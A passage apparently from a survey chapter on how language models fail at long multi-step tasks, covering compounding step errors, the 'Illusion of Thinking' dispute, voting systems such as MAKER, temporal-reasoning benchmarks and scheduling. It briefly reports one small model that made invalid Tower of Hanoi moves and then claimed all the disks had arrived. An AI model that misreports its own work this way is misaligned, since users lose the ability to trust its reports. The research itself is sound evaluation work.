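When Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on lift problems that need only a simple routine, it probably had the right method but made a mistake somewhere in a long list of actions. A validator rejects such a plan just as it rejects one built on a bad method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of failure by defining planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Execution depends on state tracking because each step starts from the state that the previous step produced.

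### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. Two steps then succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to ½ gives the length at which half of all runs succeed:

*n* = ln(½) / ln(*p*) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − *p*), for *p* close to 1.

| Step accuracy | Steps at which half of runs succeed | Steps at which 80% of runs succeed |
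|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

On a test of single steps, 99% and 99.9% accuracy look almost the same, but a model with 99.9% accuracy can handle tasks ten times as long. The "illusion" in the title is that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that a model can complete keeps growing quickly.

The formula is only a starting point, because real errors aren't independent and don't always make a run fail. One mistake can make the next more likely, so a small error can quickly lead to serious ones. A model can also detect and correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, a step accuracy of 99% effectively becomes 99.9%, and half of its runs still succeed at about 693 steps.

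### A task that supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge, because the user's words supply the plan and a dictionary in the prompt supplies the knowledge. The dictionary lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one or more words, and the model has to add their values to a running total, which is the state. If the user names "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) in that order, the totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

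In the first test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, received one word per turn and could not use chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

Step accuracy fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues compared each new total with the model's own previous total, so an old mistake didn't count against it again. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers in the context and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm, although much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect. Adding wrong answers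 to the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors caused a bigger drop, even in the largest models.

They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no errors until then, so it doesn't explain why so few runs were flawless after 15 turns. It matters more for agents that can still succeed after an occasional mistake, because it makes them less likely to recover. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three agent tests and judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text).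 They acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

When the Qwen3 models wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, they were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their chains of thought did not refer to their earlier answers, which suggests that they ignored the earlier errors instead of correcting them. Asking models to check their previous total worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the context also helped, but this is safe only when the recent turns contain everything the model needs.

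In further tests, models were almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from keeping the state up to date while doing something else.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. No model managed more than six without a chain of thought, but reasoning models did far better. The last column shows what *p*ⁿ implies for each result.

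| Reasoning model | Steps in one reply | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. These figures come from only 20 to 50 runs per model, and they measure reliability over a long calculation better than they measure state tracking. The order of the words doesn't matter, as with the flips of a light switch, so a model that sees them all at once doesn't have to track each intermediate total. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, and they again did much better with one.

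### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
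- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk. To solve it with *n* disks, the player must move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

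Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around seven or eight disks on Tower of Hanoi. Close to that point, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning collapses at high complexity and that they don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

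The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote. It made three main objections. First, models sometimes stop a long list on purpose and write that the pattern continues. Second, the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the test penalized models for not solving them. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

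The objection about River Crossing is right. The program test shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could have carried it out, and it used only a few trials and a puzzle whose solution is in many textbooks. The argument about output limits is weaker, because most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen calculates that, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12. He suggests that the models estimate incorrectly how much room they have.

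In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They also pointed out that models make mistakes partway through rather than simply stopping early. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a long chain of thought. On a seven-disk puzzle, it made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It kept writing invalid moves until move 63 of 127, where it stopped and stated that all the disks had arrived.

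Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the output-limit explanation, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule.

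The result on River Crossing was the opposite. When the puzzles were solvable, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. The solution is long but easy, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and at least part of the failure on River Crossing was specific to the models Apple tested.

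The evidence shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences well before they reached their token limits, even when they were given the method, but not that their reasoning collapsed. A constant error rate per step is enough to explain the sudden drop in success. In one of Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to a constant step accuracy of 99.3%. The same accuracy would give 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. The point of failure was also not fixed, since GPT-5 produced a valid lift plan of 1,729 actions.

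Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that *p*ⁿ itself fits poorly, and proposed a formula for the case where small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold. For a task of length *c*, it has two adjustable numbers: *r*, which measures the noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2 it simplifies to

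accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²)).

The table compares it with *p*ⁿ when both give 50% at the same length, *L*.

| Length of task | Independent errors (*p*ⁿ) | Accumulating errors (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ *L* | 84% | over 99.9% |
| ½ *L* | 71% | 94% |
| *L* | 50% | 50% |
| 2 *L* | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays close to perfect for longer and then drops more steeply, which can look like a collapse on a chart. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to three models. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli report that a version of the formula based on uncorrelated errors fits about as well, but they prefer theirs because its values of *q* are easier to interpret.

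### The 8-puzzle

In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3 × 3 grid, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. None of the 181,440 solvable boards needs more than 31 moves, but the puzzle has no simple routine like the one for Tower of Hanoi. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random boards to solve without tools. They tried three prompts: the rules alone, three worked examples that show the board after every move, and three examples that imitate a search program.

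When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board it had reached. One version of the prompt didn't mention the failure, another named the error, and a third also gave the length of the shortest solution. The table shows each model's best result under any prompt.

| Model | First attempt | With further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% |
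| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |

Models often failed by trying an invalid move, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the gap, which means they had lost track of the board. In other runs, the model returned to an earlier board, stopped before the goal, refused, or asked for clarification.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles with the search examples and the most detailed feedback, taking an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. But with the ordinary worked examples, its results got worse as the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18% with no information about their errors, so restarting from a correct board may have helped them most.

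In a final test, the software kept track of the board. At each turn, the model received the current position, every valid move and the previous move, and had to return a single move. No model solved any puzzle within the limit of 50 moves. All of GPT-5-Thinking's runs ended in a loop. GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit, averaging 47 valid moves for about six steps of progress.

Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the state. But the setup made planning unusually hard. Each request was for one move and included only the previous move, so a model had to plan from scratch every time and had no record of the boards it had seen earlier. It had the right state but no lasting plan of the kind Bratman describes. The test does show that an accurate state isn't enough by itself. But it used only 50 boards from one game, so it is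 weak evidence of how well these models plan elsewhere.

### One step per call

If long histories cause errors, a system can give the model only what it needs for the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, repeats the same cycle for every move:

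1. The software sends the model the current position and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It throws away replies in the wrong format, because a badly formed answer often comes with bad reasoning.
3. It asks again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It sends the winning position to the next call.

If each reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

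1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

If each move has a probability *p* = 0.99 of being correct and there is no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring the winning move to lead by three votes raises that chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. MAKER completed the task without an error, using relatively small models that don't produce a long chain of thought.

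In this run, the system as a whole tracks the state, but the model doesn't. Each call makes a single move from the current position and doesn't need the history of earlier moves. The software stores the position, removes most mistakes before they can spread, and passes the updated position to the next call. The model doesn't plan the task either, because people have already split it into steps. Meyerson and colleagues present this design as a strength, since engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts in a similar way. The result is good evidence for the argument that agents must track state, because a model that would soon go wrong alone can work for a million steps when something else keeps the state correct.

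Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such failures in practice. They put the best strategy in the prompt and had models make one move per call. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2, a newer model run at low reasoning effort, also had such steps once there were 15 checkers of each colour. The hard steps differed from model to model, so they don't seem to be inherently hard.

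A model that sees only the current position also can't detect an earlier wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives it a little more context. The software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead helps because a bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. When it generated one move per call, it solved puzzles with only up to 11 of each colour, which take 143 moves.

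GPT-5.2 also benefited from having its own earlier moves in context. When the first of its eight moves was right, the later ones nearly always were too, and on the larger puzzles it did better when it could write many moves per call than when it wrote only one. A model's own history can therefore help or hurt its later moves, depending on whether that history is correct.

Both systems need a complete description of the state, and the state must not change while the software counts votes. So, like outside checks on formal plans, they are hard to apply to an agent that has to book a venue or answer emails.

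## Tests of reasoning about dates, durations and order

An agent that books a venue may have to work out which date "Friday week" is, whether two bookings overlap, and how long a dinner usually lasts. Researchers test these abilities with short written questions, and the time that passes during the test doesn't matter.

### What the questions look like

*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) includes this example of date arithmetic: "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" Going back 27 years from 4 May 2025 covers 9,862 days, including seven leap days. The other 138 days lead to 17 December 1997. Someone who reads 5/4 as 5 April gets 18 November 1997, and the test accepts both answers.

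One question about order is whether the first Moon landing happened before the fall of the Berlin Wall. A model can answer it by recalling the years 1969 and 1989 and comparing them. A question about typical duration, such as whether a haircut usually takes 30 seconds, 30 minutes or 30 days, can be answered without any comparison, using only general knowledge about haircuts.

The answers to other questions depend on the date. Bhatia and colleagues ask, for example, which football team Omid Namazi played for in 1990 (the Maryland Bays). The answer to a present-tense question, such as who the Prime Minister is, can change after the researchers finish the test. Piryani and colleagues note that most test sets are fixed snapshots, and that the few that are regularly updated are expensive to maintain.

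Many events last for some time, so "before" and "after" are not enough to describe how they relate. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed every possible relation between two intervals. The table compares events with a drive from 9:00 to 15:00.

| Relation to the drive | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Breakfast, 7:00–8:00 | Ends before the drive starts |
| Meets | Loading, 8:00–9:00 | Ends exactly when the drive starts |
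| Overlaps | Rain, 8:00–11:00 | Starts first and ends partway through |
| Starts | A radio programme, 9:00–10:00 | Starts with the drive and ends sooner |
| During | Lunch, 12:00–13:00 | Starts later and ends sooner |
| Finishes | A phone call, 14:00–15:00 | Starts later and ends with the drive |
| Equal | The driver's shift, 9:00–15:00 | Starts and ends with the drive |

Each relation except "equal" has a converse (the drive is *after* breakfast, for example), which makes 13 in all. Relations also combine, so if loading meets the drive and the drive meets unloading, loading is before unloading.

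### Separating reasoning from recall

A model that correctly orders the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall may have compared their dates, or it may have repeated an order that appeared often in its training text. Early test collections such as TRAM and TimeBench contain many questions that can be answered either way. TRAM has multiple-choice questions about order, frequency, duration and arithmetic, and TimeBench combines ten existing tests.

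Test of Time, which Bahare Fatemi and colleagues released in 2024, avoids the problem by using invented facts. A question in its style might state that E15 held a post from 1961 to 1970, E22 from 1970 to 1978 and E9 from 1978 to 1985, and then ask who came directly after E15. A model has to work out the answer, E22, from the dates given, because these facts appear in no textbook. A separate part of the test covers practical calculations, such as those involving time zones and schedules.

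Both parts are hard for small models. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The median score was 50% on the calculations and 43% on the invented facts.

Real events are still useful for checking whether a model can apply what it knows. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested models on pairs of major events from Wikipedia's pages on individual years. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 ordered the pairs with about chance accuracy. Other models did better as the gap between the events grew, but they improved less than one would expect given that they could usually date the events, so evidently they did not always compare the dates they knew.

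### Putting a whole list in order

A long chain of thought seems to fix much of this. Wongchamcharoen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 sort lists of events already in their training data. The work was motivated by finance, where researchers test forecasts on past data and tell the model to ignore anything that happened later, which can work only if the model can identify which events came later.

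As the lists grew, the share that models got entirely right fell sharply, but the rank correlation between their order and the true one stayed high. The two measures can differ a lot. If a model swaps two neighbouring events in a list of ten, the answer is wrong, but the usual rank correlation is still

1 − (6 × 2) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.99.

The models mostly kept nearby events in order and failed to produce one timeline without mistakes.

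GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes on lists of any length tested. With low or minimal effort, it got worse on longer lists, as the older models did. A model that writes out the dates can sort what it has written, much as writing down each arrangement of the cups lets a model track them one update at a time. Some tasks also required selecting the events that met a condition before sorting them. Most failures on these tasks came from the selection, and GPT-5 at medium or high effort again made no mistakes.

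### Puzzles with facts to look up

GPT-5 did much worse when it had to combine known dates with the calendar. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) generated 600 puzzles in which a model must find every date that meets a list of conditions. For example, the conditions might be that the date is in the year the Berlin Wall fell, is a Friday, and is the 13th of a month. The correct answer is both 13 January and 13 October 1989. A second version of each puzzle states the dates explicitly, replacing "the year the Berlin Wall fell" with "1989". None of the models in the table had tools.

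| Model | Facts to recall | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

A large part of the failure therefore came from recalling facts or from using them alongside the other conditions. Web search consistently helped, but models nearly always did best when the puzzle gave the dates, which is surprising because Wang and Dong had checked that the historical events were easy to find. Giving GPT-5 a tool for running code lowered its score on the original puzzles. More detailed instructions to reason step by step also lowered it, from 55.3% to 47.3%.

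One of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30 puzzles. This is only a rough guide to human performance, but it suggests that the puzzles are tedious even for someone who can look everything up. The models tested all date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

### Converting between calendars

Calendar conversion is a good task to give to a program. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) combines a little date arithmetic with conversion between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Shaka, Hebrew, Islamic or Persian calendar. For example, what is the Hebrew date ten days after 1 July 2025? The Gregorian date is 11 July, which is 15 Tammuz 5785.

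One test used 37,380 generated questions, set on 21 dates between 1960 and 2060. Six models without long chains of thought, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5%. The reasoning model o1 scored 59.3%. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by less than one point, to 43.7%.

Accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. The conversion is the same kind of calculation for 2060 as for 1990, so the drop suggests that the models partly relied on dates that appeared in their training data. They were also better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the way dates usually appear on the web.

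The models averaged 19 points higher on yes-or-no questions than on questions that required a date. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to the 50% chance of guessing right. But the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes", so a model that tended to agree with the user would have scored well without doing any conversion.

Miao and colleagues then built an agent in which GPT-4o writes a short Python program, the software runs it, and GPT-4o answers from the result. The program can call a function that converts dates. The agent averaged 95.31% and used far fewer tokens than o1. However, they had used the same function to produce the correct answers, so the score measures how well GPT-4o can translate a question into code, much as a language model can translate a request into PDDL for a classical planner. It is still good evidence that a system can answer these questions without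 a model that knows the Hebrew calendar.

### Timelines in stories

Ordinary stories often contain no date to pass to a function. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 passages that place events mostly relative to each other. The passages had a median of 17 events, and five models had to fill in a complete grid of Allen's relations for each one. The models were cheap, and all the queries cost about $9 in total.

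A program that always answered "before" would be right for 60.7% of the pairs, so the researchers used macro-F1 rather than accuracy as their main measure. For each relation, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all 13 relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Always answering "before" scores 0.058, while the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.270.

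Formatting errors caused much of the shortfall. Models often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row, and the scoring program then discarded the whole row. DeepSeek lost 40% of its answers because their rows were discarded or because it left them out. A more lenient scoring program recovered many of these answers, which raised DeepSeek's macro-F1 to 0.301 and its accuracy to about the level of always answering "before".

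The grid also allowed a consistency check that needs no answer key. If a model writes that breakfast is before the drive, it should also write that the drive is after breakfast.

| Model | Pairs where the two answers conflict | Accuracy on the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 58.5% |

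The two most consistent models were also the most accurate, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek hardly ever contradicted itself in this way and still got a quarter of its answers wrong. When the researchers replaced each model's answers with the closest logically possible set, accuracy on the relations the model had already given changed by at most 2.5 points.

Most errors came from misreading the passage rather than from failing to combine relations. A model that failed to combine relations would often relate loading to the drive and the drive to unloading correctly, but get the relation between loading and unloading wrong. At most 4.4% of any model's errors on events two or more sentences apart fit this pattern. Partial overlaps were the hardest relation, with an F1 of 0.07 or less for every model. DeepSeek also did worse on flashbacks. It got about 92% of before-and-after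 pairs right when the story or the list of events followed the true order, but 74% when both put the later event first.

In the answer key for 32 passages, the researchers wrongly treated "meets" as transitive, so that loading would "meet" unloading in the delivery example. Leaving out these passages didn't change the ranking. The researchers also haven't measured how often two people would agree on the relations, so the scores don't show how far the models are from human performance.

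### Moving the present

People also judge events by how far they are from now. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models anonymised timelines, stated a current year, and asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how close an event was to that year. They then moved the current year along the timeline. Wherever the current year was, the ratings peaked there and fell for earlier and later events.

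The four models behaved similarly for events up to about 50 years from the present. For more distant events, Qwen3-30B's ratings stayed close to zero, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini sometimes rated an event as close to the present. The test did not define correct ratings, so it is hard to call this a mistake. The test shows that models can adopt a "now" given in the prompt, but not that they would notice when it was out of date.

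### Dates in pieces

Some errors may begin before the first layer of the network. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, pays no attention to where a year ends and a month begins. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao give the example of "20250312", which can become "202", "503" and "12". They measure the damage with a fragmentation ratio,

*F* = 0.10 × *split* + 0.10 × *lost* + 0.05 × (*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30 × *θ*.

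*Split* is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and *lost* is 1 if it loses the separators. *N* is the number of tokens and *N*₀ the number in an ideal split. *θ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the tokens differ from the ideal ones. Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into "102", "716" and "06". The ideal split also has three tokens, but none of Llama 3's tokens match them, so *F* = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

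Heavy fragmentation coincided with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on unusual dates, such as those far in the past or future. But such dates are also rarer in training text, which could cause the same drop. The differences between models don't fit well with the idea that fragmentation lowers accuracy either. Qwen's tokeniser has an average fragmentation ratio of 0.55 and Llama 3's has 0.29, yet Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57% on the three tasks and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50%. Bhatia and colleagues also found that models can put split dates back together internally, and that larger models do so in earlier layers.

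A follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), narrows the claim. It tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages and compared two predictors of failure, date fragmentation and how accurately a linear probe could read the year from the model's activations. Fragmentation was the better predictor in languages with little training text, such as Hausa, where one tokeniser breaks even the month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. In languages with plenty of text, such as English, models mostly coped with split digits, and the probe's accuracy was the better predictor. These are correlations, and some scores are hard to explain with either predictor. GPT-4o scored higher in Arabic (71.3%) than in English (54.3%), although Arabic dates are often more fragmented.

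### Whether there is one temporal ability

Researchers often divide temporal reasoning into arithmetic (calculating with dates) and semantics (understanding order and causes). If either were a general ability, a model that improved at it on one test should also improve on another. Abbood and colleagues checked this with two benchmarks, TRAM and Test of Time, each divided into an arithmetic part and a semantic part. They trained six models separately on each part by rewarding correct answers, then tested every trained model on all four parts. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

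| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantics | Test of Time arithmetic | Test of Time semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantics | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Test of Time arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Test of Time semantics | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

Training raised scores by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the part a model trained on, but changed them by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the same kind of task in the other test. The researchers point out that gains from the same training method carry over between different mathematics tests, so the method alone doesn't explain the result.

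Even the large gains overstate what the models learned about time. Abbood and colleagues found that the transfer within TRAM came mostly from learning the answer format, which probably also explains part of the gain on the trained task. One model started at 10% on TRAM's semantic questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring program must have been unable to parse many of its answers.

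They also trained models by rewarding wrong answers. The effect was again largest on the part used for training, but it spread further. Models trained to fail Test of Time's arithmetic part lost 26 points on that part, 12 on the benchmark's semantic part and 10 on TRAM's arithmetic. This might mean that the tasks share something after all, or just that training a model to give wrong answers makes it worse at answering in general.

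Abbood and colleagues wanted to find out which abilities the training improved, so they had GPT-4o rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. When they then trained models on questions chosen for their quantitative or logical demands, the models' scores for everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and verbal comprehension rose more than their scores for quantitative or logical reasoning. Training on non-temporal questions with much higher quantitative and logical demands improved those two abilities, but average accuracy on the temporal questions barely changed (−0.06 points).

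Abbood and colleagues conclude that current tests largely reward remembering how time typically works. The claim about knowledge is less secure than the transfer result because it depends on GPT-4o's ratings of the questions. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the same questions, the two models gave the same score for everyday knowledge only 27% of the time. Under Gemini's ratings, knowledge still improved more than reasoning, but the gain was mainly in knowledge of the social sciences.

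The division into arithmetic and semantics may also be poor. Test of Time's semantic part includes questions that require counting events or calculating durations, and GPT-4o rated far more questions as highly quantitative in that part than in the arithmetic part. If the groups are badly labelled, poor transfer between them doesn't prove that no general ability exists. Model size may matter too. The six models had 3 to 12 billion parameters. In a single run with a 32-billion-parameter model, training on TRAM's arithmetic raised the score on Test of Time's arithmetic by 3.7 points, almost as much as it raised the score on TRAM itself.

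For now, it is safer to treat temporal reasoning as a group of skills than as one ability. GPT-5 can sort a long list of events perfectly and still fail almost half of the Time Puzzles, and a model that writes good calendar code may have little knowledge of calendars. Planning relies on some of these skills more than others. Checking whether a truck will arrive by 17:00 takes a subtraction that any program can do. When two trucks need the same crane, the planner must recognise that their times overlap. This is easy when the times are explicit, but overlap was the relation that models most often missed when they had to infer it from a story.

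## Planning with durations, deadlines and shared resources

When actions have durations, a plan also needs a start time for each action, which makes it a schedule. Suppose two crates must be packed before a truck can take both to a depot. Crate A takes three hours to pack, crate B takes two, and the drive takes four. Work starts at 9:00. If each crate has its own packing machine, both can be packed at the same time, and the truck arrives after max(3, 2) + 4 = 7 hours, at 16:00. If they share one machine, they have to be packed one after the other, and the truck arrives after 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 hours, at 18:00. If the depot closes at 17:00, only the first schedule works, although both contain the same three actions.

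So far it makes no difference which crate goes into the shared machine first. That changes if an inspector has to spend two hours on crate B before the truck leaves.

| Machines | Crate A packed | Crate B packed | Crate B inspected | Truck arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9:00–12:00 | 9:00–11:00 | 11:00–13:00 | 17:00 |
| One, A first | 9:00–12:00 | 12:00–14:00 | 14:00–16:00 | 20:00 |
| One, B first | 11:00–14:00 | 9:00–11:00 | 11:00–13:00 | 18:00 |

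Packing B first saves two hours because the inspection can happen while the machine packs A. The machine could pack ten crates in 3,628,800 different orders.

If task *i* starts at time *sᵢ* and lasts *pᵢ*, and task *j* has to wait for it, then

*sⱼ* ≥ *sᵢ* + *pᵢ*.

A precedence constraint requires one task to finish before another starts. A resource constraint requires that the tasks running at any moment don't together need more of a resource than is available. With precedence constraints alone, a program can calculate every task's earliest start time by going through the tasks once. Limited resources and deadlines make the problem NP-complete. A program can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method always finds a valid one quickly.

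### Early tests on trips and meetings

Two tests from 2024, TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN, present planning problems with times and dates in everyday language. TravelPlanner has models draw up itineraries. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as testing whether the itineraries are plausible more than testing temporal reasoning.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra et al., 2024) gave models all the flight, map and calendar information in the prompt, so they only had to plan. The three tasks were finding a time for a meeting, visiting friends who are free at different times and places, and planning a trip through several cities using only direct flights. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip-planning problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%. When the trip had ten cities, every model scored below 5%.

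*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes the test as "already saturated" by the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller GPT-5-mini, however, solved 88% of the calendar problems but only 24% of the problems about visiting friends and 2% of the trip-planning problems.

Ding and colleagues thought that NATURAL PLAN required little more than basic clock arithmetic, so they designed Temporal Constraint-based Planning (TCP). Each of its 600 problems is a conversation between two people who have to complete three tasks within a day or a week. They mention how long each task takes, which tasks depend on others, and when each person is available. The model then answers a question about the best schedule.

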